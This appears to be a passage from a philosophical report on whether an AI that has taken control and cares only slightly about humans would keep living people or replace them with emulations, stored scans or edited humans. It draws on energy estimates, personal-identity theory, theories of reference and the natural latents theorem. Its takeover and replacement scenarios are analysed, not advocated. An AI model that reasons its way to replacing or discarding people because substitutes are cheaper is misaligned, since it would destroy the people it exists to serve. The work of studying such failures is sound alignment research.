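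The table gives a rough calculation, devised for this report, of how much power could be saved. Humanity uses about 2,400 watts of primary energy per person. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so an emulation on equally efficient hardware would need about the same. A stored record needs almost no power, and the table assumes one milliwatt for occasional checks and repairs. The last column divides 380 terawatts, a trillionth of the Sun's output, by each figure.

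| What the AI keeps | Power for each individual | How many a trillionth of the Sun's output could support |
|---|---|---|
| A living person, at today's energy use | 2,400 watts | 160 billion |
| An emulation as efficient as a brain | 20 watts | 19 trillion |
| A stored record | 0.001 watts (assumed) | 380 quadrillion |

The resources that support one living person could run 120 emulations. An AI that wants as many individuals as possible therefore gets more of what it wants by replacing everybody with emulations if it values each emulation at more than 1/120 of a living person. For a record, the threshold is about one part in 2.4 million. A value without a limit is therefore dangerous if the AI gives even slight credit to a substitute that needs far fewer resources.

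A value with a limit is much safer. Suppose the AI wants only the people alive now to be safe, and would give up as much as a trillionth of the Sun's output to achieve this completely. Keeping 8.2 billion people at today's energy use takes about 20 terawatts, and emulating them all would take about 0.16 terawatts. Emulation would therefore save only about 5 percent of the energy the AI is willing to give up. If the AI thinks emulation satisfies its concern even 10 percent less well than ordinary life, it will keep the people.

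That comparison leaves out the Earth. The planet receives about 21 million watts of sunlight for each person alive, which is roughly a million times what an emulation would use and far more than a concern of this size would justify. The AI would have to move people into habitats that needed much less energy and be able to make their food efficiently. Delay could be an even greater obstacle. A participant in the 2023 exchange estimated that sparing the Earth might delay an AI's expansion by a month, and Christiano thought that keeping the planet habitable would cause roughly that much delay. A month is about seventeen times the longest delay that an AI with a concern of one trillionth would accept, even if it valued each of the next five billion years equally.

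Christiano mentioned freezing people and reviving them later as a way round this. He thought that might still require only a little kindness. So an AI that cared about the people now alive, but only to a limited degree, might still turn everyone into a stored record for a time. Whether this would save them or kill them depends on what it takes for a person to survive.

### These people, or people in general

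A substitute could take the place of living people only if it could supply what the AI cares about. In the 2023 thread on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano argued that substitutes would not satisfy human concern for animals. People may have some preferences about how cows look, which "highly optimized cow-shaped objects" would satisfy better than cows do. But people also care a little about actual cows getting what they actually want, and cow-shaped objects would not help with that.

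In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a similar attitude towards valuable things in general. He described a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. Someone with this bias may value a thing as that particular thing, and not merely for the value it contains. Cohen contrasted this with utilitarianism, which he said treats the people and things that have value as dispensable. If people matter only for the happiness they contain, then replacing them with something happier is an improvement.

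An AI concerned for humanity as a type might count everything that qualifies as human, while an AI concerned for particular people would count how many of those alive when it took control are still alive and well. If the AI replaces eight billion people with a trillion improved ones, the first count rises about 125-fold and the second falls to zero. Improvements in the new people don't raise the second count, because none of them were alive when the AI took control.

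This protection could hold even if the AI is a maximizer that tries to preserve as much existing value as possible. Such an AI might still sacrifice one member of E to save five others, but it wouldn't sacrifice anyone in E to make room for someone new.

The AI would not need to know everyone by name, since "the people alive on this date" is enough to pick them out, but the phrase would have to keep referring to the same people. If the AI took it to mean whoever is alive at each later moment, people who died would no longer count and their replacements would. An AI that wanted a high proportion of currently living people to be satisfied could then improve its score by killing the dissatisfied. The two readings give the same results as long as the AI never gets a chance to replace anybody, so its early experience might not distinguish them. This is an inference from the definitions, but it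 suggests that a concern for existing people could change into a concern for a type without any obvious change in how the AI stated it.

People have both kinds of concern. One participant in the exchange observed that humans often go to great lengths to protect endangered species while doing very little for what individual animals want. The participant drew the hopeful conclusion that almost any measure of human wishes should show that people don't want to die or go extinct. An AI that treated humans as conservationists treat a rare toad would keep some alive, but it might keep only a small breeding population, and it would have no strong reason to protect any particular person.

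The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the essay collection that includes Cohen's paper, sets out the three considerations behind his conservatism. They would rule out different substitutes for living people. The first is that a thing can have value as the particular thing it is. This counts against replacing people, but perhaps not against editing them, if an edited person is still the same person. The second is that some things should be accepted as given, which counts against editing as well. The third is personal value, which a thing has because of its relationship to someone. An AI would value people in this way only if it cared about its relationships with them.

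Love is the most familiar example of personal value. Someone who loves Alice does not want to replace her with a woman who is like her but funnier and more patient. This would be hard to explain if love were only a response to her good qualities. The philosopher Niko Kolodny explains it by arguing that love consists partly in valuing a relationship, and the other woman has no history with the person who loves Alice. An AI has exchanged messages with many people, but it is far from clear that it would value those exchanges in this way, and it has had none with billions of others.

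An account based on attachment has a similar limitation. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that people become attached to things that are part of their lives, even things of fairly neutral value, and that breaking an attachment hurts. This is a reason to prefer things somebody is attached to over things nobody is attached to. People are attached to each other, so an AI with a slight concern for them would have a reason not to replace one person and leave others to grieve. That reason seems to disappear if the AI replaces everyone at once, because nobody would be left to miss them.

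A more promising starting point is that a person's life can go well or badly for that person. Some defenders of conservatism base it on concern for the good of such beings. Replacing people with happier ones does the original people no good, so an AI that wanted things to go well for them would have no reason to do it. The AI wouldn't need to share a history with anyone or regard people as especially fine examples of anything. This concern is very close to what Christiano meant by kindness, which already resists replacement as long as the AI keeps the word "existing" in its description of whom to help. Habryka expected that word, among others, to look confused or arbitrary on reflection.

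Cohen's bias protects living people only up to a point, because a sufficiently better replacement could still outweigh it. Concern for the people in E also gives no direct support to people born later. Soares described even a favourable outcome of slight kindness as a small, limited and "ultimately-childless" future.

### Whether an emulation would be a survivor

A concern for particular people rules out clones and improved humans, but it doesn't settle the case of emulations. Some philosophers think an emulation of Alice would be Alice herself, not a different person who resembles her. Andrea Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* compares the two main theories of what we are. The theories differ on when someone continues to exist, so whether a particular outcome would be our extinction depends on which theory is right.

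According to *animalism*, a person is a biological organism of the species *Homo sapiens*. The organism's parts can change, but it survives only as long as its internal organization continues to a sufficient degree. A computer program has no such organization. If an AI scanned everybody and then used their bodies as raw material, animalists would say that humanity was extinct, even if the emulations made from the scans were happy. Animalists disagree about whether a person ceases to exist at death or whether a corpse may still be one of us. An AI that held the second view and cared only that people *existed* could presumably satisfy that concern by keeping corpses well preserved.

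The *psychological approach* holds that people are minds or selves. Many people think that if surgeons moved someone's brain into another body and the mind went with it, the person would wake up in the new body. On this approach, someone whose mental life had all ended would be gone even if machines kept the body alive. Supporters disagree about which mental features matter, how much continuity is needed, and whether it has to come from the same brain or can come from any suitable chain of causes.

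These details decide most of the cases here. If a chain of causes is enough for survival and the right computation can produce a mind, people could survive as emulations, and perhaps also survive a thousand years as stored data before someone revived them. If the same brain has to continue, people would not survive in either case, though they might if the brain itself were frozen. If conscious minds require living tissue, emulations are not people. Sauchelli notes that if survival requires continuity of memory, an event that broke everyone's chains of memory could be an existential risk. On that view, an AI that edited people and erased their memories might have killed them even though their bodies were unharmed.

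A record that nobody ever runs is probably the clearest case. It has no experiences or continuing mental life, so the psychological approach gives no obvious reason to count it as a living person, and at most it keeps open the possibility of one.

If an AI ran Alice's scan twice, the two emulations would soon have different thoughts, so they couldn't both be the original Alice. Derek Parfit argued that identity isn't what matters in such cases, and that someone with two mental continuations would have kept what is worth wanting in survival, even though neither was strictly the same person. An AI that agreed could regard mass emulation as a complete success while accepting that, strictly speaking, everyone had ceased to exist.

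Sauchelli points out that intuitions about extinction often favour the psychological approach, but doesn't argue for either theory. Suppose the environment deteriorated so badly that people had to replace everything except their nervous systems, or the upper parts of their brains, with artificial material. Under animalism, this would be our extinction even if everybody came out of it thinking and talking as before. Many people who worry about existential risk would disagree. Sauchelli nevertheless doubts that present kinds of AI could count as one of us, and is not yet convinced that digital systems can have our form of consciousness.

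Elizabeth Finneron-Burns has proposed a definition of humanity that would exclude emulations for a different reason. She argues that in discussions of extinction, humanity should mean "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", because this fits what we value about it. We may care that human bodies go on existing and achieving things. Sauchelli replies that this bodily kinship can't guide choices, such as which policies to adopt, without some further reason why it matters.

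An AI might never settle this dispute, but it wouldn't have to if it cared about what people want. Soares reported that most people he met were sceptical that an upload would count as them. He thought most would call it death if their bodies were destroyed and a stored copy of their brain was later run in a simulation. An AI could respect that refusal without deciding whether it was based on good metaphysics, and could offer emulation to those who wanted it. If the AI cared only that people continued to exist, their refusal would not in itself be a reason to hold back, and the AI would act on whichever theory of survival it found most convincing. Its choice of theory would then matter a great deal, because the most permissive theories allow the outcomes that take the fewest resources.

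Soares had not usually mentioned these possibilities when he said he expected everyone to die, because they seemed unlikely to him and most people would regard them as death anyway. After Christiano objected, Soares was "somewhat persuaded" that leaving them out could mislead. He considered adding a footnote saying that some simulation of a person might run again one day, and that he didn't find this particularly comforting.

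### Whether optimized humans would still be people

One participant in the 2023 exchange was much less worried about substitutes. Soares had said that whatever AIs did with weak agents would probably be little better than killing everyone. The participant replied that an AI might have some strange notion of what is valuable about humans, and might satisfy it best with a superstimulus version optimized to an extreme, but was willing to bet that the results would still be "basically people" in the ways the participant cared about.

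The bet is more plausible for some features than for others. If an AI valued good conversation and kept making its humans better at it, they would probably need to understand each other, remember things and have something to talk about, so much of what makes someone a person might be preserved too. Valuing symmetry or approval would preserve very little of this. The office creatures in AI 2027 may be alive and enthusiastic, but they approve of everything, so they don't seem to have much judgement of their own.

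A single missing feature could also spoil the result. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a superintelligence that shares every human value except the liking for novelty, and steers towards a future that repeats the same best day for ever. They don't think this is likely and use it only to show how much one omission can matter. An AI that removed its humans' capacity for boredom could produce much the same future without their objecting.

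Sauchelli's discussion of descendants suggests a stricter test than being optimized in some respect. Suppose that people evolved into a new species whose members could appreciate most of our culture, speak some of our languages and improve on our technology. Many people would not call that extinction. Edited humans who could do these things would have a fair claim to be humanity's successors, and a future full of them might be good. A process that only produced internet text would probably fail the test, even if it could recite every book humans had written.

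But the bet is about what kind of beings would exist, so it could be right without helping anyone alive now. If the AI gradually changed existing people into its optimized humans, some of them might survive, depending on how much it changed them and which theory of survival is true. If it grew the optimized humans from scratch and used the existing population for materials, it would kill eight billion people.

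## What fixes reference when a theory changes

An AI that is unsure whether emulations or edited people satisfy its old concern for humans might try to settle the matter by working out what that concern was about all along. If there is a fact about this, a careful AI could discover it, and some translations of the concern would be mistakes; otherwise the AI has to choose. Philosophers of language have long argued about what makes a word refer to one thing and not another, and *Reference* (Devitt 1998) surveys their answers. These philosophers mostly had human speakers in mind, so applying their theories to an AI's concept of a human is largely inference.

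### Vulcan, water and grue

On the descriptive account, a term refers to whatever fits the beliefs that speakers attach to it. "Aristotle" refers to the last great philosopher of antiquity or, in a looser version, to whoever fits most of what people believe about Aristotle. This explains how a term can fail to refer. "Vulcan" was supposed to name a planet between Mercury and the Sun, but there is no such planet, so the name refers to nothing. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, David Lewis applied a descriptive account to science by defining a theory's new terms using terms that people already understood.

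If this account is right, an AI's concept of a human refers to whatever fits most of its early beliefs about humans. Those beliefs might include that humans have bodies, that they want things, and that each of them stays the same person from year to year. The concept would still refer to humans if the AI corrected one of these beliefs, but if it overturned most of them, the concept would refer to nothing, even though humans still existed. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes a similar danger, in which an AI with useful safety properties might stop believing that human beings really exist and then do something catastrophic.

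Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued, against the descriptive account, that speakers can refer to something without knowing a description that picks it out. Some people's only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb. That belief is false, but it is still about Einstein, so something other than the description must fix the name's reference. On the causal account, someone first attaches the name to a person or thing, and later speakers inherit the reference from earlier ones. Speakers introduce a word for a natural kind using samples, and the word refers to everything with the same internal structure as those samples.

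The standard example is Twin Earth, which Putnam made famous in *Meaning and Reference* (1973). Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes the same as H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew this chemistry, and people on both had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But the word already referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had been using it for.

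The causal account is much more favorable to faithful translation. An AI's concept of a human would refer to whatever kind of thing had prompted its use, however mistaken the AI had been about that kind. Learning what people are made of would be like learning the chemistry of water. The AI would be learning more about the same kind of thing, so it would be mistaken to conclude that there were no humans.

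This also bears on Habryka's comparison between an AI's early concern for others and people's former concern for the gods. People named the Sun in response to a real object, though they were wrong about its size, distance and composition. Thunder, rather than a god, prompted the name "Thor", yet hardly anyone concludes that the name referred to an electrical discharge. Hao explains in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that critics accuse the causal theory of making reference too easy, while descriptive theories can't explain how terms keep referring when theories change. Hao defends a hybrid, in which the description attached to a term is about causes.

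On a hybrid account, "human" looks much more like "Sun" than like "Thor". "What this person wants" is harder to classify. People's choices and objections would prompt the AI to use the concept, but the AI might decide that whatever causes them doesn't resemble wanting closely enough for the concept to refer to it.

Lewis later added a third ingredient, which is that reference favours natural categories, whose members really resemble one another. Suppose "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented, applies to things that are green if someone examines them before 2100 and blue otherwise. Every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue, so past use of the word "green" fits both categories. On this view, "green" refers to green because grue is a less natural category.

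For "human", naturalness would rule out a category such as "living people until the AI takes control, and stored scans after that". It would be a less clear guide to choosing between the human species, a good category for a biologist, and minds of a certain type, which may be a good one for a psychologist. A wider category, such as agents in general, might even be more natural than either. The AI would also need some way to measure naturalness. If it measured this by how briefly it could define a category in its own ontology, an ontological shift would change the measure too.

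### A person is also a mammal and a customer

The causal account also has a well-known gap. People presumably learned to use "horse" from a few horses, but each of those animals was also a mammal and perhaps a pet. The word's causal link to the animals is the same whichever of these kinds we consider, so it can't explain why the word refers to horses and not to mammals or pets. Devitt calls this the *qua*-problem, from the Latin for "as", because we need to know whether the animals served as samples *as* horses, *as* mammals or *as* pets.

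The people an AI deals with are members of *Homo sapiens*, but they are also primates, speakers of a language, and customers of the company that built it. An AI concerned with members of *Homo sapiens* might protect everybody, while one concerned with the company's customers might stop caring about them when the company closed. The reference of "water" was easier to fix because chemistry found one outstanding candidate for what the samples had in common.

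Even a single sample can be ambiguous. W. V. Quine imagined a foreign speaker who says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears, and argued that nothing could settle whether the word refers to rabbits, undetached rabbit parts or brief stages in a rabbit's life. This ambiguity could matter in practice if an AI had technology advanced enough to separate things that now always occur together, as rabbits, their parts and their stages do. If the AI cared about momentary stages of people, a perfect simulation of one good second might satisfy it as well as a whole life would.

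A description could help to select the right kind. If someone introduces "horse" as the name of an *animal*, that rules out pets and investments. Brigandt (2005), in *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change*, uses a case in biology to argue that the causal theory is incomplete even for natural kinds. In an AI, the task a concept was used for might also help to select the kind. A concept used to predict who would reply to a message might be about speakers, and one used to decide whose objections to respect might be about beings that can object. A concern for humans could have developed from either concept.

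### Newton's mass and the human being

Sometimes a word has two good candidates for its referent, and its past use partly fits each. Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) gives the example of "mass" as physicists used it before relativity. Pärnpuu puts the change to relativity among the hardest kind of ontological shift, because handling it requires understanding both theories, not just a rule for matching their terms.

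Newton's physics has one quantity called mass. In relativity there are two. An object's *proper mass*, m, is the mass it has when measured at rest. Its *relativistic mass*, M, grows with its speed v:

M = m / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. Newtonians believed that an object's momentum is its mass times its velocity. This is true of relativistic mass and false of proper mass. They also believed that mass is the same for every observer, however the observer is moving, which is true of proper mass and false of relativistic mass.

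Newtonians' measurements couldn't have favoured either rest mass or relativistic mass. At 30 kilometres a second, roughly the Earth's orbital speed, the two differ by five parts in a billion. At 60 percent of the speed of light they differ by a quarter, but no Newtonian was measuring the mass of anything moving that fast.

Field concluded that there was no fact about which quantity the Newtonian word "mass" had referred to, and that it *partially referred* to both. A Newtonian's statement about mass is then true if it is true of both quantities, false if it is false of both, and otherwise neither. Thomas Kuhn had gone further by denying, in a passage that appears in *Meaning spaces*, that the Newtonian and Einsteinian terms have the same physical referents, even at low speeds, where the measurements agree.

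Physicists who know the same equations of relativity still disagree over which quantity should be called mass. The physicist Matt Strassler warns that treating relativity as Newton's theory plus relativistic mass leads to many mistakes. For example, Newton's rule that force equals mass times acceleration doesn't always hold for relativistic mass. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, defends the concept as an integral part of the theory, because a particle becomes harder to accelerate near the speed of light.

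Cases like this may be unusual. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, accepts that scientific terms have imprecise definitions, but argues that this doesn't normally make their reference indeterminate. A term with an imprecise definition still has a definite referent if only one thing comes close to fitting the definition.

"Human" has mostly been in that fortunate position. Every human mind anyone has met came with a living human organism, and nearly every such organism came with a mind. Emulation would separate the two, much as the two kinds of mass differ at high speeds. If "human" partially refers to the organism and partially to a psychological pattern that a computer could continue, Field's rule would treat four statements as follows.

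| Statement | Taken as about organisms | Taken as about psychological patterns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans survive if the AI leaves them alone | True | True | True |
| Humans survive if it destroys their bodies and runs emulations | False | True | Neither |
| Humans survive if it keeps their bodies alive without minds | True | False | Neither |
| Humans survive if it destroys their bodies and keeps records that it never runs | False | False | False |

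So people who think an old value doesn't settle how to translate it into new concepts would be only partly right. Even an AI that knew all the facts would find no answer to whether its concern for humans had covered emulated people. But it would be plainly wrong to think that keeping records of people was enough to satisfy that concern.

Much then depends on how the AI treats "neither". If it accepts only outcomes that satisfy its concern on both readings, it will leave people their bodies and their minds. If it accepts either reading, it will probably choose the one that takes fewer resources. It might also compromise and count an emulation as half a human. Under that compromise, an AI that wanted only to keep the present population safe would still keep them as they are, because emulating them would save only a small part of the resources it was willing to give up, at least if it could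 ignore those it would lose by sparing the Earth. An AI that wanted as many humans as possible would replace everyone with emulations, because the power one person uses today could run enough of them to count as 60 people.

### People, descriptions of people, or text

The speakers in Kripke's and Putnam's examples could see and touch their samples. A language model learns about humans mostly from text, so the samples that fix what its concept of a human refers to might be people, descriptions of people, or just strings of characters.

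Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the words in a language model's training text are connected to people and things by the history of their use. They compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. If ants happened to trace it in the sand, it would mean nothing. If a student called Luke texted it after reading it in a short article, he would be wrong, because Gödel proved this. But his message would still be about Peano, since Luke got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. A language model's training text has the same kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen think this may be enough for the model's words to refer, provided the model counts as a member of the community. They find its membership plausible but don't claim to prove it.

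They also accept that a model may belong to many communities at once, which could make its reference much less determinate than a person's. Biologists use "human" for a species, while some science fiction also uses it for uploaded minds. A model trained on both might inherit a partial reference to each before any ontological shift.

But their question is about the words a model produces, and they set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. A slight concern for humans is instead part of whatever process selects the AI's actions, and that process could respond to something quite different from what the word "human" refers to. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue similarly that when a system prints "Lucie is high risk", the fact that the output is in English doesn't guarantee that it means Lucie is high risk. They even suggest that the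 meaning of GPT-3's sentences might depend on how Common Crawl, the web archive behind much of its training data, extracts and stores text.

One simple theory is that an internal state refers to whatever reliably sets it off. Devitt describes the usual objection, that a muddy zebra can make someone think "horse". On this theory, "horse" would then refer to horses and some zebras, and nobody could be mistaken. A language model would have this problem all the time, since a well-written character in a novel sets off much the same states as a real correspondent. Its concept of a human would then refer to fictional people too, and it could satisfy a concern for humans by writing stories.

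*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) summarizes a stricter test from Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and the system's history of selection must have given the state the *function* of carrying that information. The system doesn't need eyes or hands. The test depends on why training kept the state. A state that tracks what a writer wants helps predict what the writer will say next, so it might well be about the writer. If later training kept a state because it led to answers that people rated highly, its function might be only to track signs of approval. The same AI could have some states about people and others about text, and its concern might depend on either.

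Rhee thinks any reference a language model has is derivative and comes through language. Rhee describes reference as a profile of uses, distinctions and corrections, and doubts that it is a single link between a word and a thing. On this view, a model would have to spread the profile across many numerical states. If this is right, a change in the AI's concepts might preserve part of the profile and lose the rest, so the AI could still tell people apart and answer questions about them but no longer track what they want.

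Inherited reference also helps less once the AI starts to form its own concepts. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) examines the view that a language model only passes on the meaning of human writing, as a library does, and raises what it calls the novel reference problem against that view. A concept that an AI invented during an ontological shift would have no history of human use from which to inherit its reference, and translation is the step from the old concept to such a new one.

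A concept's reference can also shift without anyone deciding to change it. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland, but Europeans misunderstood the name and kept using it for the island until it became the island's name. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) treat training as first anchoring an AI's categories to the world, and discuss a cancer detector whose categories later drift. If an AI spent centuries dealing mainly with emulations and rarely with living people, its concept of a human might shift in the same way and come to refer to the emulations.

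In their paper on alien content, Cappelen and Dever argue that what fixes reference is itself contingent. This is a more basic challenge to the idea that a careful AI could simply look up what its concern was about. The causal account fits human languages partly because people care who began a chain of uses and accept correction from experts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still means beeches by "beech", because they would defer to people who know trees. The descriptive account might better fit the language of creatures who ignored the history of their words and never deferred to anyone.

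What an AI's concept refers to may depend on how the AI is disposed to correct itself. Suppose it discovers that a friendly correspondent was a simple program. Depending on its dispositions, it would conclude either that it had mistaken a program for a human or that some humans are programs. Its concept of "human" would be most likely to refer to people if it deferred to them about who is human, as most of us defer to botanists about which trees are beeches. But an AI that improves itself may also revise its habits of deference.

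### Knowing what a concept referred to and not caring

If an AI gets past all these difficulties and establishes that its old concept of a human referred to living people, it has learned something about the history of that concept. This does not determine whether it will go on to protect living people.

We can't learn from a theory of reference whether an AI's concern for humans would stay with humans or move to anything with the right features. Some of our own concerns are of the first type and some are of the second. The word "water" refers to H₂O, so a thirsty traveller from Earth who learned the chemistry would agree that there was no water on Twin Earth, only a similar liquid, XYZ. The traveller would drink a glass of it anyway, having only wanted something cool that relieved thirst. But a parent who learned that their child had been secretly exchanged for a perfect duplicate would want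 the original child back.

Nobody seems to have developed this point for an AI's values. Pärnpuu comes closest, with the example of a Christian who loses her faith but goes on helping the poor. The Christian still understands what her other goals were, such as going to church every Sunday, but she may stop pursuing them.

The causal account widens this gap, because it puts part of what fixes reference outside the AI. Two identical AIs could have learned from the same text, written by people in one case and produced by chance in the other. The first AI's concept of a human would refer to people and the second's to nothing, yet given the same inputs they would do the same things. What a concept refers to can affect an AI's choices only if the AI looks into where the concept came from and wants to act on what it finds.

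An AI could also keep referring to people but help something else instead. If Luke wanted to give Peano a prize but mistakenly looked for the man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete, Gödel would get the money.

Those who expect a capable AI to carry its values over intact need more than the fact that its old concern was about living people. The AI must also want its concern to remain about them. It might adopt a general policy of tracking whatever each old concept referred to because this serves its main purpose, and extending the policy to a weak value would then take little extra effort. But the AI could also apply the policy only to its main purpose.

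If an AI translated a weak value carelessly into its new concepts, more thought might not correct the mistake. The AI might work out exactly what its concern had been about, out of curiosity or because it needed a good theory of human language, and still not change its plans. It could also stay wrong about the referent forever without anything going badly by its own standards.

Even if "human" had a definite referent, the AI could come to care about something else, so settling the referent wouldn't settle how its old value translates into new concepts. That freedom could benefit people where reference is indeterminate. Someone who loves jade and learns that the name covers two different minerals can go on loving both. Similarly, an AI that had become attached to both human organisms and human minds wouldn't need to know which of them "human" had meant. It would also have a reason to keep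 living people, since neither an emulation without a human body nor a body without a mind would have both.

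## Whether a new world model would still contain the concept of a human

An AI can keep caring about living people only if its new world model contains something that corresponds to them. If any good world model had to contain a concept very close to "human", most of the work of translating the AI's concern into the new model would already be done. But if better models tend to divide the world up differently, the AI would have to build the concept from parts, and a weak concern would give it little reason to do so.

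*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that whether a concept survives depends on its type. Fundamental physics has changed radically since ancient Greece, but people still think of dogs much as the Greeks did. The features people use to tell dogs from other things may be roughly the best ones available, so an AI might replace its theoretical concepts repeatedly while keeping its everyday ones, including "person". The essay offers no experiments, but there is now a relevant theorem and a good deal of evidence from neural networks.

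### What two good models must have in common

The theorem in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same things. Two of their observations, X₁ and X₂, could be the detailed states of two separate portions of gas in a container. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every possible combination of X₁ and X₂, but they explain these observations with different *latent variables*, quantities that an agent infers and doesn't observe directly. Alice uses Λᴬ, which might be temperature, and Bob uses Λᴮ, which might come from some physics she has never heard of. Alice wants to know when Λᴬ is sure to be a function of Λᴮ, so that anyone who knew the value of Λᴮ could work out the value of Λᴬ.

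The answer depends on two conditions. A latent variable satisfies *mediation* if, once you know its value, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

If one part of a gas at equilibrium is hot, another part probably is too. But once you know the temperature, you can learn practically nothing about the molecules' motions in one part from their exact motions in the other, because collisions scramble them. Temperature therefore mediates between the two parts. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's variable and Bob's each mediate between the two observations in this way, so each agent has fully explained how the observations are connected.

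A latent variable satisfies *redundancy* if either observation alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Temperature satisfies this too, at least very nearly, since a thermometer in either portion gives the same reading. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*.

If Alice's variable Λᴬ is redundant, it can be computed from either portion of the gas alone, as f₁(X₁) or as f₂(X₂). Because Bob's variable Λᴮ mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent when Λᴮ is held fixed at any value, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither can vary. So Λᴬ has just one possible value for each value of Λᴮ, which makes it a function of Λᴮ. In the gas example, Bob's variable has to contain all the information the two portions share, including the information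 about temperature.

No weaker condition gives Alice this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because once you know X₁, learning it again tells you nothing new about X₂. If Alice's variable is to be a function of any variable Bob might choose, it must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and, by the same argument, of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If her variable combined the temperature with the speed of one molecule in the first portion, it would still mediate, but Bob could leave out the molecule's speed. He might include it anyway, so a concept that fails the redundancy test isn't necessarily lost, but Alice can't count on it surviving.

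De Blanc's agent had to keep a region at a certain temperature, then adopted a quantum model that might not mention atoms. If the new model explains why separate parts of the region are equally warm, it contains enough information to calculate the temperature, which would help the agent.

Perfect redundancy is rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved an approximate version, which measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. (A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.) In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, except when the coin is almost fair. Seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem's bound is twice this figure, so knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits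 of uncertainty about the majority.

### The species, the person and the person's welfare

Nobody seems to have worked out what the theorem implies for an AI's concern about humans, so what follows is inference. The theorem helps most with the concept of humans as a kind. An online post, also called *Natural Latents*, uses dogs as an example. Someone who thinks of dogs as a kind wants to keep track of what is true of dogs in general, separately from the details of any one dog. A summary of those general properties would be a natural latent between individual dogs.

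The same should hold for people. If you divided humanity at random into two halves, you could learn from either half that humans sleep, talk, raise children and have roughly 20,000 genes. Once you knew such general facts, studying one half would tell you little more about the other, except about the families and friends of the people you studied. So a model that explained why people everywhere are so alike would contain the information about what they have in common.

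A commenter on the *Natural Latents* post thought this reasoning was circular, because it starts from "dogs are things" and works backwards. The study of heat, by contrast, began with an observation anyone could make and arrived at its concepts later. The theorem has a similar weakness, since it assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂. If their observations are sorted into individual people from the start, they already have the concept of a person. An AI could instead divide its observations by camera or by hour. Different cameras would still share a lot of information about people, but it would be mixed with information about buildings and weather.

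For an individual, the two observations could be the same woman on Monday and on Tuesday. Her face, her genome and most of her memories persist. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case as a system in which one part stays the same while everything else gets scrambled. The constant part is approximately a natural latent between the earlier and later states. A new model that explained why the woman on Tuesday resembles the woman on Monday would therefore contain whatever persists in her, and an AI could use that to keep track of the particular people alive when it took control.

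However, a scan of her brain would contain much of the same lasting information, and under the theorem the scan is one more observation of that information. Whether she is alive is also redundant information, since her pulse, breathing and voice all show it, so a good new model should contain that fact too. The AI could then tell a living woman from a record of her, but the theorem doesn't determine which of them the AI's concern was about.

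A person's welfare fits the theorem much less well. Suppose someone's life is equally likely to be going well or badly, and any single observation, such as an expression or a remark, indicates which with 90 percent accuracy. Each observation then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Doubling that gives 0.94 bits, when there was only one bit to learn, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. At 99 percent accuracy, the doubled figure would be 0.16 bits. An AI could get closer to that by combining many observations into two large batches, which Wentworth and Lorell recommend for other cases. But this works only if the person's welfare stays the same while the AI collects the observations, and a passing pain that leaves no trace is hardly redundant.

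Some wishes are much more redundant than others. Most people's wish to stay alive shows almost every day in how they cross the road, what they eat, whether they see a doctor and what they say when asked. Almost nothing they do or say shows what would make their lives better in a thousand years. If redundancy is a good guide, a new world model is more likely to contain the wish to stay alive than the wishes that matter for a good future.

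### When one model replaces the other

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they can disagree about other things. An AI changes its world model to make better predictions, so the theorem doesn't apply to everything the old model covered. Wentworth and Lorell apply it to science. If an old theory already predicted two parts of the world correctly, and a new theory fully explains how those parts are connected, any natural latent of the old theory over them will carry forward. This is how general relativity can reduce to Newton's gravity in the cases that Newton got right.

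An AI's old concept of a human is most likely to survive where the old model was already accurate. Even a fairly crude model can predict that people have bodies, answer when spoken to and die without air. The concept is less likely to survive where the old model was wrong, for example if it classified anything that converses like a person as a person.

The new model also has to explain the connections between observations of people, and it will do so only if the AI still models people in detail. An AI that had stopped predicting individuals, either to save computing power or because it no longer needed the predictions, might have a model that suited its purposes better but contained no concept of a human. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, because the new model wouldn't satisfy mediation.

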